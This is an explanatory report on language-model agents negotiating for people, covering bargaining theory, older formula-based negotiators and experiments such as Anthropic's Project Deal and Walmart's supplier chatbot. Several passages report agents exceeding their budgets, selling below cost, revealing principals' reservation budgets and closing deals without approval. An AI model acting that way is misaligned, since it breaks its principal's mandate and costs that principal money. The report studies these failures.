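# When both sides of a negotiation are language models acting for humans

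## What happens when two people each send a language model to negotiate?

Two people or companies each instruct a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to negotiate for them. The models exchange messages and offers. If they agree on terms, the two sides have a deal to carry out that they did not negotiate themselves.

In economists' terms, the *principal* is the person or company for whom a model negotiates and who bears the result, and the *agent* is the language model, together with its instructions and tools. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what such systems could do to markets, identifies autonomy as the new feature, because older software fetched information and left the reasoning to the user, whereas an agent receives a goal in ordinary language and decides how to pursue it. Lawyers use "agent"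 more narrowly, for someone with the power to bind another person, and a language model does not gain that power just because engineers call it an agent.

Agents are attractive mostly because they save time. For small purchases, the time spent searching, asking for quotes and haggling can be worth more than the money saved. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to replace some human intermediaries, but they think the larger effect may come from agents doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Negotiating a small business's coffee contract is a fair example.

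### A café, a roaster and $2,400

A café needs 50 kg of coffee a month for a year, 600 kg in all, and a roaster can supply it. The café will pay at most $18 per kg, and the roaster will accept no less than $14. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each principal would accept rather than have no deal. A reservation value usually depends on the principal's alternatives. For example, the café has no reason to pay this roaster more than $18 if another supplier sells comparable beans at that price. The range between the two figures is the *bargaining zone*, the terms that both principals prefer to no deal. If the roaster needed at least $19, there would be no bargaining zone, and both agents would do best to walk away.

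At a price of *p* dollars per kg, the café gains (18 − *p*) × 600 dollars over the year and the roaster gains (*p* − 14) × 600. These add up to 4 × 600 = $2,400 at any price in the zone, because *p* cancels out. This total gain from a deal compared with no deal is the *surplus*, and the price only determines how it is divided. The agents settle on $16.50, which gives the café $900 and the roaster $1,500. A price of $16 would have split the surplus evenly, so the extra fifty cents per kg moved $300 from the café to the roaster.

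Neither principal can see that division. The café owner knows that $16.50 is $1.50 below the limit, but not how much lower the roaster would have gone.

The agents also agree on "prompt delivery", which the café owner takes to mean the next day and the roaster takes to mean within a week. The $2,400 doesn't reflect this difference, which will matter to the café if it runs out of beans.

### From the interview to the summary

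Each principal first tells a model, in a chat or on a form, what to obtain and what to avoid. These instructions form the *mandate*, which is what the principal has authorised, including goals, limits and any matters that need approval first. The café's mandate covers 50 kg a month for a year at no more than $18. If the owner wants to hear about any longer commitment before the agent accepts it, the mandate includes that too.

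Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways this step can fail. The first is that people cannot fully or consistently state what they want. An owner whose coffee has always arrived the next morning, for example, may not think to mention delivery. The second is that a model can misread what people do state. Better models reduce the second problem but may not reduce the first.

Software then turns the answers into instructions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of agents haggling over a car, describes a typical design. The model receives a system prompt once, at the start. This text sets out the model's role, the general strategy, the terms open to negotiation with their permitted ranges, and the principal's preferences. At every turn, the software adds a second prompt with the full conversation so far, the current offer and directions for the next move.

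Some of that text does not come from the principal. The car study's standard prompt tells both sides that making a deal is important and that they should seriously consider offers that seem reasonable. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The organisers merged each entrant's prompt with standard instructions, which included a reminder that the agents could walk away. Both additions are sensible, but the first pushes agents toward a deal and the second pushes them away from one. A café owner who never sees the standard text will not know which the agent received.

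The café's agent might open at $15 and the roaster's might ask for $17.50, each with a sentence or two in support. Each agent receives only part of what the other writes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of a supplier and a buyer, the proposing agent fills in a form with a public and a private part. The software sends the other side only the public part, which contains a quantity, a payment and a brief message. The private part contains the agent's reasoning and its current estimate of the buyer's type. The supplier needs this estimate because it starts with only a probability that the buyer has high demand and must infer the rest from the buyer's behaviour.

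Reservation values have weaker protection. The model needs the figure to bargain, so the prompt it uses to write its public messages also contains the figure. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in price negotiations, includes secrecy among the "hard rules" of its buyer prompt, but the software doesn't enforce this rule, and a model can fail to follow it.

The same prompt defines the buyer's objective as the reservation price minus the agreed price if there is a deal, and zero if there is none. A purchase above the reservation price therefore scores worse than no deal. The formula is the café's calculation above, applied to a single unit. The rules also forbid the buyer from lowering its offers, so its bids can only stay the same or rise towards the seller's.

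At some point one agent accepts. For this to mean anything, both sides need a way to tell a *binding offer*, a proposal that creates an obligation if accepted, from mere talk. "Could you do something nearer $16?" is talk. People rely on tone and custom to tell the difference, and sometimes go to court when that fails. The designers of these experiments rely on format:

- In *TERMS-Bench* an agent declares either an offer or an acceptance, and an acceptance takes the other side's current offer exactly as it stands.
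- *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) requires a special marker containing the price, and a deal closes only when both participants confirm the same price in consecutive messages.
- In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a simulated marketplace, talks end when the two agents reach an identical contract, when time runs out, or when the terms would leave one side worse off than no deal.

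These rules work for numbers. The marker rule even requires the agents to quote the price in the same unit as the listing, so that nobody confirms a total for the whole lot when the other side means a price per item. But a check for identical terms compares only what the agents wrote. Two agents that both confirm "$16.50 per kg, prompt delivery" pass it even though the café and the roaster expect different things from "prompt delivery".

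The software then records the deal and sends each principal a summary: 50 kg a month for twelve months, $16.50 per kg, prompt delivery. Some systems ask the principals to approve the terms before the deal becomes final. Others do not. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings without going back to them for approval. Principals reviewing the terms would catch a price of $19, but they would probably miss the ambiguity in "prompt", because each would find the word satisfactory. They would discover the disagreement at the first late delivery, and a court might then have to choose between the two readings.

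### When a person stays in the conversation

Much of what people call AI negotiation doesn't involve a model bargaining for someone. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (September 2026) summarises a framework in which Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University classify the uses of AI by where it sits. An AI can sit in front of a party and bargain for it, beside the party as a coach, behind it in support of a team, or between the parties as a mediator. The model makes and answers offers for a principal only in the first seat.

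Asking a chatbot for advice is more familiar than sending it to negotiate. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* reports that jobseekers ask chatbots for salary negotiation scripts, then rework them using their own experience and market data. These jobseekers still decide what to say to the employer.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 243 people on how much that choice changes the outcome. Participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that had a different private value for each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model. An Advisor proposed a move that the player could accept or reject, a Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted, and a Delegate moved for the player. On each turn, players could also ignore the help and move for themselves.

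Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised groups' total surplus. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to what they call a human filter. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach altered or ignored many of them. The Delegate's proposals also raised the surplus of players who were not using it by 21.6%.

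That is evidence for letting the agent act, but the game suits delegation unusually well because an offer like seven red chips for three green ones leaves nothing to interpret. The wording of a contract can be ambiguous, so a person who reads each message before it goes out can also ask what "prompt" means.

When a model negotiates with a human, one party still has first-hand knowledge of what was said. Suppose that only the roaster used an agent. The café owner would read the phrase "prompt delivery" before agreeing to it, could ask for next-day delivery, and would remember the answer. When both sides use agents, neither party has that knowledge, and if they later disagree, they have only the transcript and the summary to consult.

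### Commercial use in 2026

Large companies already use AI agents to negotiate purchases from suppliers. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that do this at scale. Walmart's agent, the best documented of the three, negotiates with people.

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many to negotiate properly with each. About a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). In January 2021, Walmart's Canadian business began a three-month pilot with a chatbot from the software company Pactum, starting with goods and services that stores use but do not sell, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot mainly sought better payment terms. In return, it could offer suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart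 ended their contracts. Previously, Walmart could end them immediately. Such a trade can enlarge the surplus as well as divide it, if the notice is worth more to the supplier than it costs Walmart.

Of the 89 suppliers that took part, 64% reached an agreement, in an average of 11 days, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved. After Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the share of suppliers reaching an agreement rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%. One of the article's authors ran the project at Walmart, and Walmart's buyers picked suppliers they thought would welcome a negotiation, so the figures show that the system works, but not that it beats a human buyer. Without the system, most of these suppliers would have had no human buyer to talk to. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart still uses Pactum to negotiate payment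 terms and price discounts.

According to Harvard Business Review, Walmart's chatbot negotiates with human suppliers. It has less freedom than the café's agent because Walmart's staff fixed the acceptable trade-offs beforehand, structured scripts guided the exchange, and the legal team checked both the script and the resulting contract. IEEE Spectrum's *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* describes the version that Walmart and Maersk, the Danish shipping company, use with small vendors. Language models analyse the purchase and earlier ones like it, within limits the client has set, and a chatbot sends the vendor perhaps three options to answer yes or no. The models assemble information and do not write new clauses, so if a word like "prompt" caused trouble in such a contract, it would have come from a lawyer.

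The three companies differ in how much control they leave to people. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone has used a system described as semi-autonomous for maintenance and operations contracts, in which the software can adjust prices within set limits while people make the critical decisions.

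So Walmart has a model on one side only, and Maersk appears to as well, since its vendor is described as choosing among options. The evidence for Vodafone is indirect. In TelcoTitans' *Battle of the bots*, the procurement chiefs of Vodafone and its competitor BT discuss bots negotiating with each other as something that will come when the technology matures, which suggests that Vodafone's system has been dealing with people. Vaccaro and colleagues do cite a 2023 report of agents negotiating legal contracts with each other, but most of what researchers know about bargaining with a model on each side comes from experiments. The largest is Vaccaro and colleagues' own competition, which grew to more than 180,000 negotiations by MIT Sloan's count.

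## What did research on automated negotiation establish before language models?

Economists had a theory of bargaining decades before language models existed, and by the 1990s computer scientists were building programs that negotiated by formula. Their results help with the question of what price two capable bargainers ought to reach, which the café's $16.50 doesn't settle. They also explain why some deals fail even though both sides would gain from them. But nearly all of this work is about numbers, and a coffee contract also includes terms expressed in words.

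### Why $16 is the natural benchmark

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from bargaining. He expressed each person's gain as *utility*, a number for how much the person wants an outcome, with zero for no deal. He then set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, without modelling offers and counter-offers: no other available deal would be better for both people, people in symmetrical positions gain equally, and removing deals they would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The units of utility are arbitrary, so doubling all of one person's numbers should not change the deal either. Nash proved that only one outcome meets all these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two gains.

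For the café and the roaster, the product is (18 − *p*) × (*p* − 14), leaving out the 600 kg that multiplies both gains. At the agents' price of $16.50, it is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. At $16, it reaches its maximum of 2 × 2 = 4, and each side would gain $1,200. Whenever both sides value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.

The product of the parties' gains matters more in choosing a deal when they cannot compensate each other with money. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine possessions between them to barter, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Bill's units are not comparable with Jack's, so the difference does not make the deal unfair to Jack.

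Nash assumed the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. The café's agent does not know that the roaster would go down to $14, so it cannot calculate $16. Settling at $16.50 therefore does not prove it bargained badly. The benchmark is useful mainly to someone who knows both sides' limits, such as the designer of an experiment.

### What patience and the first move are worth

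*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the offers themselves. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Players value a gain less the later they receive it, and a *discount factor* d expresses how much less. If d is 0.9, a gain of $100 in the next round is worth $90 now.

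Suppose whoever proposes can secure a share *x* of the surplus. The other player could refuse, become the proposer and secure *x* one round later, which is worth d*x* today. The first player therefore must offer d*x* and has no reason to offer more. The first player keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − d*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the surplus. If the café moves first, it gains about $1,263 of the $2,400 surplus, at a price of about $15.89 per kg. If the roaster moves first, the price is about $16.11. As d approaches 1, the advantage of moving first disappears and both prices approach Nash's $16.

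Differences in patience can matter far more than who starts. If the first proposer has discount factor d₁ and the other player d₂, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A café with a factor of 0.8, facing a roaster with 0.9, gets only 36% of the surplus even when it moves first, and pays about $16.57. An owner who is about to run out of coffee could therefore pay about $16.50 even if neither agent makes a mistake.

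The right to make offers also affects the price. In their lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) change the rules so that only one player may make offers. That player then gets the whole surplus, however impatient he is, as long as delay leaves the players worse off. If only the café could make offers, the theoretical price would be $14. Whoever writes the software that hosts a negotiation therefore has some influence over the price, even without seeing any offers.

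When one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the theory again predicts that the proposer keeps everything, but Osborne and Rubinstein note that many experiments with people end near an even split or a two-to-one split. People care about fairness, and many would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer. Rubinstein's model also has the players agree in the first round, because each can work out where a refusal would lead. That makes it a convenient benchmark for language models but a poor description of haggling, where the two sides don't know each other's limits.

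### Deals that private information prevents

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the two sides cannot see each other's valuations, some worthwhile deals have to fail. They considered a seller with one indivisible object, say a used bicycle, and one buyer, under the following conditions:

- Each person knows what the bicycle is worth to them, and regards the other's value as a random draw from a known range, independent of their own.
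- Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both people care only about their average gain, and money is worth the same to them whatever they own.
- Either can stay away if they expect to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the bicycle is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

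Each side gains by misstating its value. A buyer who would pay $70 for a bicycle does better by claiming $60, if the claim lowers the price. One way to remove this incentive is to charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value, so that neither person's claim affects the amount that person pays or receives. But if the bicycle is worth $50 to the seller, the buyer pays $50 and the seller receives $70, so someone else has to supply the missing $20, which is the entire surplus. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum average subsidy of $16.67, which equals the average surplus from trade.

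Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example completes only the trades in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One simple procedure that achieves this has both people name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his value plus $8.33. If her value is $50 and his is $70, she asks for $58.33, he bids $55, and they miss a deal worth $20. Over all possible pairs of values, such failures eliminate about 16% of the potential gains.

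The result does not hold under all conditions. For example, if the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 brings about every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that fully efficient trade can also be possible if people will pay more for the object when they are richer. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

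The theorem still applies to more capable negotiators, because the loss comes from the incentive to conceal information and not from a lack of skill. Two language models that each serve their own principal well should sometimes walk away from a deal that both principals would have wanted. If a pair of agents closed every worthwhile deal in a market that meets the theorem's conditions, at least one of them would probably be revealing more than its principal's interests allow.

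### Software that concedes by formula

A program in a real organisation rarely has the information to calculate an equilibrium. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) proposed simpler rules, developed around British Telecom's process for quoting customers for new networks. Software agents for the sales, customer service, design, legal and surveying departments negotiated over deadlines and quality. Negotiations with the outside firms that vet customers also covered price and penalties.

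Their time-based rule needs only an opening offer, a limit and a deadline *T*. By time *t*, the agent has conceded a share (*t*/*T*)^(1/*b*) of the distance from its opening offer to its limit. The designer chooses *b*. A buyer that opens at $13 and will go to $18 makes these offers:

| Time used | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $13.00 | $14.25 | $16.79 |
| 50% | $13.16 | $15.50 | $17.35 |
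| 75% | $14.19 | $16.75 | $17.72 |
| 90% | $15.95 | $17.50 | $17.90 |
| 100% | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |

Suppose the roaster opens at $19, will come down to $14 and has the same deadline as the café. If both agents use *b* = 0.2, their offers meet at $16 after 90% of the time. If both use *b* = 5, they also meet at $16, but after 8% of the time. Stubbornness on both sides therefore delays the deal without changing the price. If the café uses *b* = 0.2 and the roaster uses *b* = 5, the café buys at about $14.27, so each principal would like its own agent to be the stubborn one. But if both are stubborn and the roaster has twice as long to reach a deal, the roaster is still asking for $18.84 when the café makes its last offer of $18, and they miss out on a surplus of $2,400.

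Faratin and colleagues also let an agent imitate its counterpart's concessions or respond to a dwindling resource, such as the number of suppliers still bargaining. An agent could mix these tactics and change their weights as the deadline approached.

Programs like these need a fixed *protocol*, a set of rules for which moves an agent may make and when. In a typical protocol, the agents take turns making an offer, accepting the latest one or walking away. An agent can also try to infer the other side's limit or priorities from its offers, which researchers call *opponent modelling*. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a tournament that included a program that fits a straight line to the counterpart's offers so far and extends it by one step. Such guesses can be badly wrong. Halfway through the negotiation, a roaster with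 *b* = 0.2 has conceded 16 cents and seems close to its limit, but it can still concede $4.84.

The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared negotiating programs every year since 2010. Researchers submit agents that bargain over a fixed set of issues on a shared platform called GENIUS. Each agent uses a private formula to score possible deals. According to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, Dave de Jonge showed in 2022 that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions. It succeeded by exploiting regularities in the competition's standard problems, so the rankings may have reflected how well an agent suited those problems as much as how well it negotiated.

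### What free text changes

The ANAC and British Telecom agents relied on a numerical score for every possible deal. Faratin and colleagues calculated it by scoring each issue between 0 and 1, multiplying each score by a weight for the issue's importance, and adding up the results. If the café gave price a weight of 0.7 and delivery time 0.3, its agent could calculate how much extra to pay for next-day delivery. A language model can use such a formula, and the price tests described earlier supply one. But an owner who asks for "good beans at a fair price, and we can't run out" has given no weights, so the model has to judge the trade-off itself.

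The older systems could also negotiate only over a fixed list of issues. British Telecom's agents filled in a contract with ten kinds of entry, including the price per use, the number of uses and the penalty for a breach. Agents that negotiate in free text can raise new issues. The roaster's agent can suggest a lower price in return for payment in advance, or for a sign in the café's window, even if nobody listed either option beforehand. A new issue can increase the surplus, but the principal's instructions may not cover it.

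The assumption that matters most for the café is that an offer has one meaning. British Telecom's contract had an entry for duration, the longest time that the provider could take. A similar entry would have made the café's agent write "1 day" or "7 days", which would have prevented the misunderstanding over "prompt". Faratin and colleagues allowed for qualities as well as quantities, but their agents chose from a finite set of labels, each with a score. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues compare these older systems with language models in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). They point out that designers of formal agent languages were trying to prevent this kind of misinterpretation. It becomes possible again when agents communicate in ordinary language.

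The economics still apply when the two sides negotiate in free text. The café still has a limit, delay still has a downside, and the roaster still has a reason to hide its $14. But free text makes it much harder to calculate the best deal or to check that both sides have agreed to the same one.

### Language models against the older methods

Two studies have compared language models directly with older, formula-based negotiation programs. Both allowed only structured offers, so the language models could not use their main advantage, the ability to handle ordinary language, and the older programs did not need that ability.

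De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market. Nine programs acted as shippers, who need goods moved, and versions of the same nine acted as carriers. Every shipper bargained over price with every carrier at once, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, using shippers' preference for low prices and carriers' preference for high ones, so agreeing on a price did not guarantee a job. The simulation ran for 400 rounds with all nine programs on both sides. It also ran for 432 rounds in each of two further markets, where two programs on one side sat out in rotation.

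Among carriers in the full market, four programs tied for first place. Two calculated the offer with the best expected result, one had learned to imitate such offers, and one had learned by trial and error. The two rule-based programs came last, with average prices below the going rate. The trial-and-error program had practised only in one-to-one negotiations, and when shippers became scarce, the share of rounds in which it got a job fell from 62% to 16%. When carriers became scarce, no shipper program earned significantly more than any other. Scarcity mattered more than strategy in that case, so a good price is not necessarily evidence of an agent's skill.

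In a smaller version, De Avila-Armenta and colleagues placed each of nine openly available language models beside three of the programs, and all four dealt with the same counterparts for 40 rounds in each role. The study compared each model's earnings with those of the programs on its own side of the market, not with those of its counterparts. The language models earned significantly less than the two stronger programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly more in none. Compared with the simple rule-based program, they earned less in ten cases and more in four, and the other four results were unclear. In two of the four cases where a model earned more, it failed to get a job in most rounds and so scored zero while the program was losing money.

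Some of the failures had little to do with bargaining. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got a job in 2.5% of rounds because it ran too slowly on the researchers' workstation to answer within 90 seconds. A smaller version forfeited one negotiation because, three times in a row, it included a price when accepting an offer, though the protocol required the price field to be empty. The best of the nine models, Llama 3.3, averaged a profit of $1,264 as a shipper, compared with $1,163 for the best program alongside it. That difference could be due to chance.

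The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each had just one prompt, so 32 out of 36 is a poor guide to how the strongest models would do. The researchers also work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation. The tournament does show that a language model is not automatically better than a formula when price is the only issue.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, added people to the comparison by having 216 participants play a three-player chip-trading game much like the one in the study of advisors, coaches and delegates. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while other colours had private values between 10 cents and $1. The players made nine proposals, each offering chips of one colour for chips of another. Qian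 and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs that list the values other players might place on each colour and update the list after every response. For example, if a player refuses to give five red chips for five green ones, the program rules out every value for red below 50 cents. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

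The table gives each group's share of the largest surplus that someone who knew all the values could have arranged. The last two columns are averages for accepted trades in the three-colour game.

| Players | Share of possible surplus with 2, 3 and 4 colours | Chips given per chip received | Proposer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74%, 80%, 73% | 0.94 | $3.17 |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 62%, 54% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
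| People | 60%, 59%, 54% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 42%, 37% | 1.39 | $0.33 |

GPT-4o and the people created similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o gave away far more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Prompting the model to draft several proposals and choose among them raised its three-colour result only from 62% to 64%.

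The Bayesian agents did best by making demanding proposals that the other players often rejected, but the game suited them because they lost only a turn when a proposal was rejected. They also assumed that the other players would accept any trade they would profit from. This was true in a group made up entirely of Bayesian agents, but people turned down profitable trades.

GPT-4o's generosity matters more for a principal than the similar totals suggest. When all three players are generous, each gets back on the others' turns much of what it gives away on its own. A model that gives 1.77 chips for each one it receives could do much worse against a demanding counterpart, and Qian and colleagues warn that such counterparts might exploit it. But they never mixed the groups, so their results don't measure how much a principal would lose.

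## Which model gets the better deal, and by how much?

To measure how much more a stronger model earns for its principal, researchers have to let different models bargain over the same goods, preferably as both buyer and seller. Otherwise, a model that sells at high prices may just have had better goods or buyers who were easier to bargain with. In the largest experiments of this kind, stronger models usually get better terms, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. Sometimes a model gets more for its principal by reducing the combined gains of both sides.

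### Opus against Haiku

Unlike most such experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* ended with people handing over the goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. For a week, their agents posted listings and haggled in the office chat program, with no set protocol for making offers. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

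Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The 186 deals come from one of the all-Opus markets. It was the only one of the four whose deals people carried out, and participants learned which one it was only after filling in a survey. The people, goods and instructions were the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under each model.

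In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once with Opus selling and once with Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Based on the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Opus raised the price by an estimated $2.68 when selling and lowered it by $2.45 when buying. Each effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

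These estimates come only from completed sales, and the model also affects which sales happen. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price difference reflects that as well as its haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that this may make the estimated difference too high.

Some participants tried to gain an edge by telling their agent to bargain aggressively, for example to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference fell to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more, which could also be due to chance. But participants chose their own instructions, so this was not a controlled test of prompting, and Anthropic cites other research in which the person writing the prompt made a difference.

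### Did people with the weaker model notice?

Anthropic concluded from a survey that people with weaker models "didn't notice their disadvantage". Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Averages this close to the midpoint could mean that nearly everyone found the deals fair, or that ratings of unfairness to one party cancelled out ratings of unfairness to the other. On a seven-point scale, participants' satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with deals made by Opus. With so few participants, that result is consistent with no difference and with an advantage of about 0.7 points.

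In the survey, participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked their Opus results higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out a preference. To pass the usual test of significance, at least 20 would have had to rank the same model's results higher. Even if 70% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a test of this size would miss that preference almost half the time.

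So the survey did not detect a difference, but that does not show that people could not tell. They may also have noticed the prices and not cared much. A few dollars matter less than whether the agent bought something they wanted, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Still, the participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary principals don't. The café owner sees only one price, $16.50, and can't find out what another model would have got. That alone makes Anthropic's worry that people could lose money without realising it reasonable, even though its survey adds little support.

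### Nine older models and a budget

Studies that test more models usually don't use real goods. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Zhu and colleagues repeated each negotiation with five buyer budgets: 20% above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, and 20% below wholesale, where the right result was no deal.

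The seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. The discount from the retail price differed by 14.9 percentage points between the best and worst sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling. One likely reason is that even a weak buyer rarely pays more than the retail price, while a weak seller can concede its whole margin. In Project Deal, where used goods had no official retail price, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

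Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weaker model loses by comparing its deals with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, negotiated with a copy of itself. The price rose by 1% to 2% when one of three weaker models replaced the buyer, and fell by 7% to 14% when one replaced the seller. In the second case, the seller's profit must have fallen by a larger percentage than the price, since its costs stayed the same. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the result mostly reflects house sales and may not apply to cheaper goods.

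The weaker models also broke their instructions. Buyers were supposed to reject any price above their budget, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded it at an overall rate of 11.8%, GPT-3.5 at 6.3%, and o3, one of the strongest bargainers, at 2.7%. These breaches all happened when the budget was below the retail price. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in up to 18.5% of cases when the buyer's budget was lowest.

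Buyers with large budgets had a different problem. They were told to get the lowest possible price, yet they tended to accept the first offer within their budget. The average discount was almost nine points smaller with some budgets than with others. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer that isn't allowed to pay more than the wholesale price gets either a large discount or nothing. But some buyers with budgets above the retail price paid more than retail, often after the seller asked for the budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match. A café owner who authorises $25 per kg to be safe may therefore pay more than one who authorises $18.

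The rates are a poor guide to current models because all nine models are now obsolete, and the newer ones among them avoided the worst of these errors. GPT-3.5, for example, powered the original ChatGPT in 2022.

### Sorting eager buyers from reluctant ones

Researchers who score a negotiation also have to distinguish binding offers from talk. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each exchange to find the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted it, so any misreading affected the results. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Only offers and acceptances count, so the software can calculate every concession exactly, and the agents can still argue in messages.

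Their tournament had five models, all among the strongest available at release. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, there was a price that would suit both sides. The table shows the average share of the surplus each model won on those listings, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

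| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better overall, probably because every negotiation opened with the seller's listing price. The gap between the best and worst models was similar in both roles (25 and 28 points), which is another reason to doubt that the seller's model always matters more. Individual pairings differed even more. In the deals it made, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6% of the surplus when buying from o3, while o3 kept 61.8% when buying from DeepSeek-V3. Those shares of the café's $2,400 would be about $280 and $1,480.

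Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to *price discrimination*, which means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. Suppose the roaster faces two cafés, one willing to pay up to $18 per kg and the other up to $16, but can't tell which is which. It asks each for $17.50, then $16.50, then $15.50. The first café might accept $17.50, while the second holds out until $15.50. The roaster then sells to both and earns $2 per kg more from the first than it would have with a fixed price of $15.50. If it had fixed the price at $17.50, it would have lost the second café.

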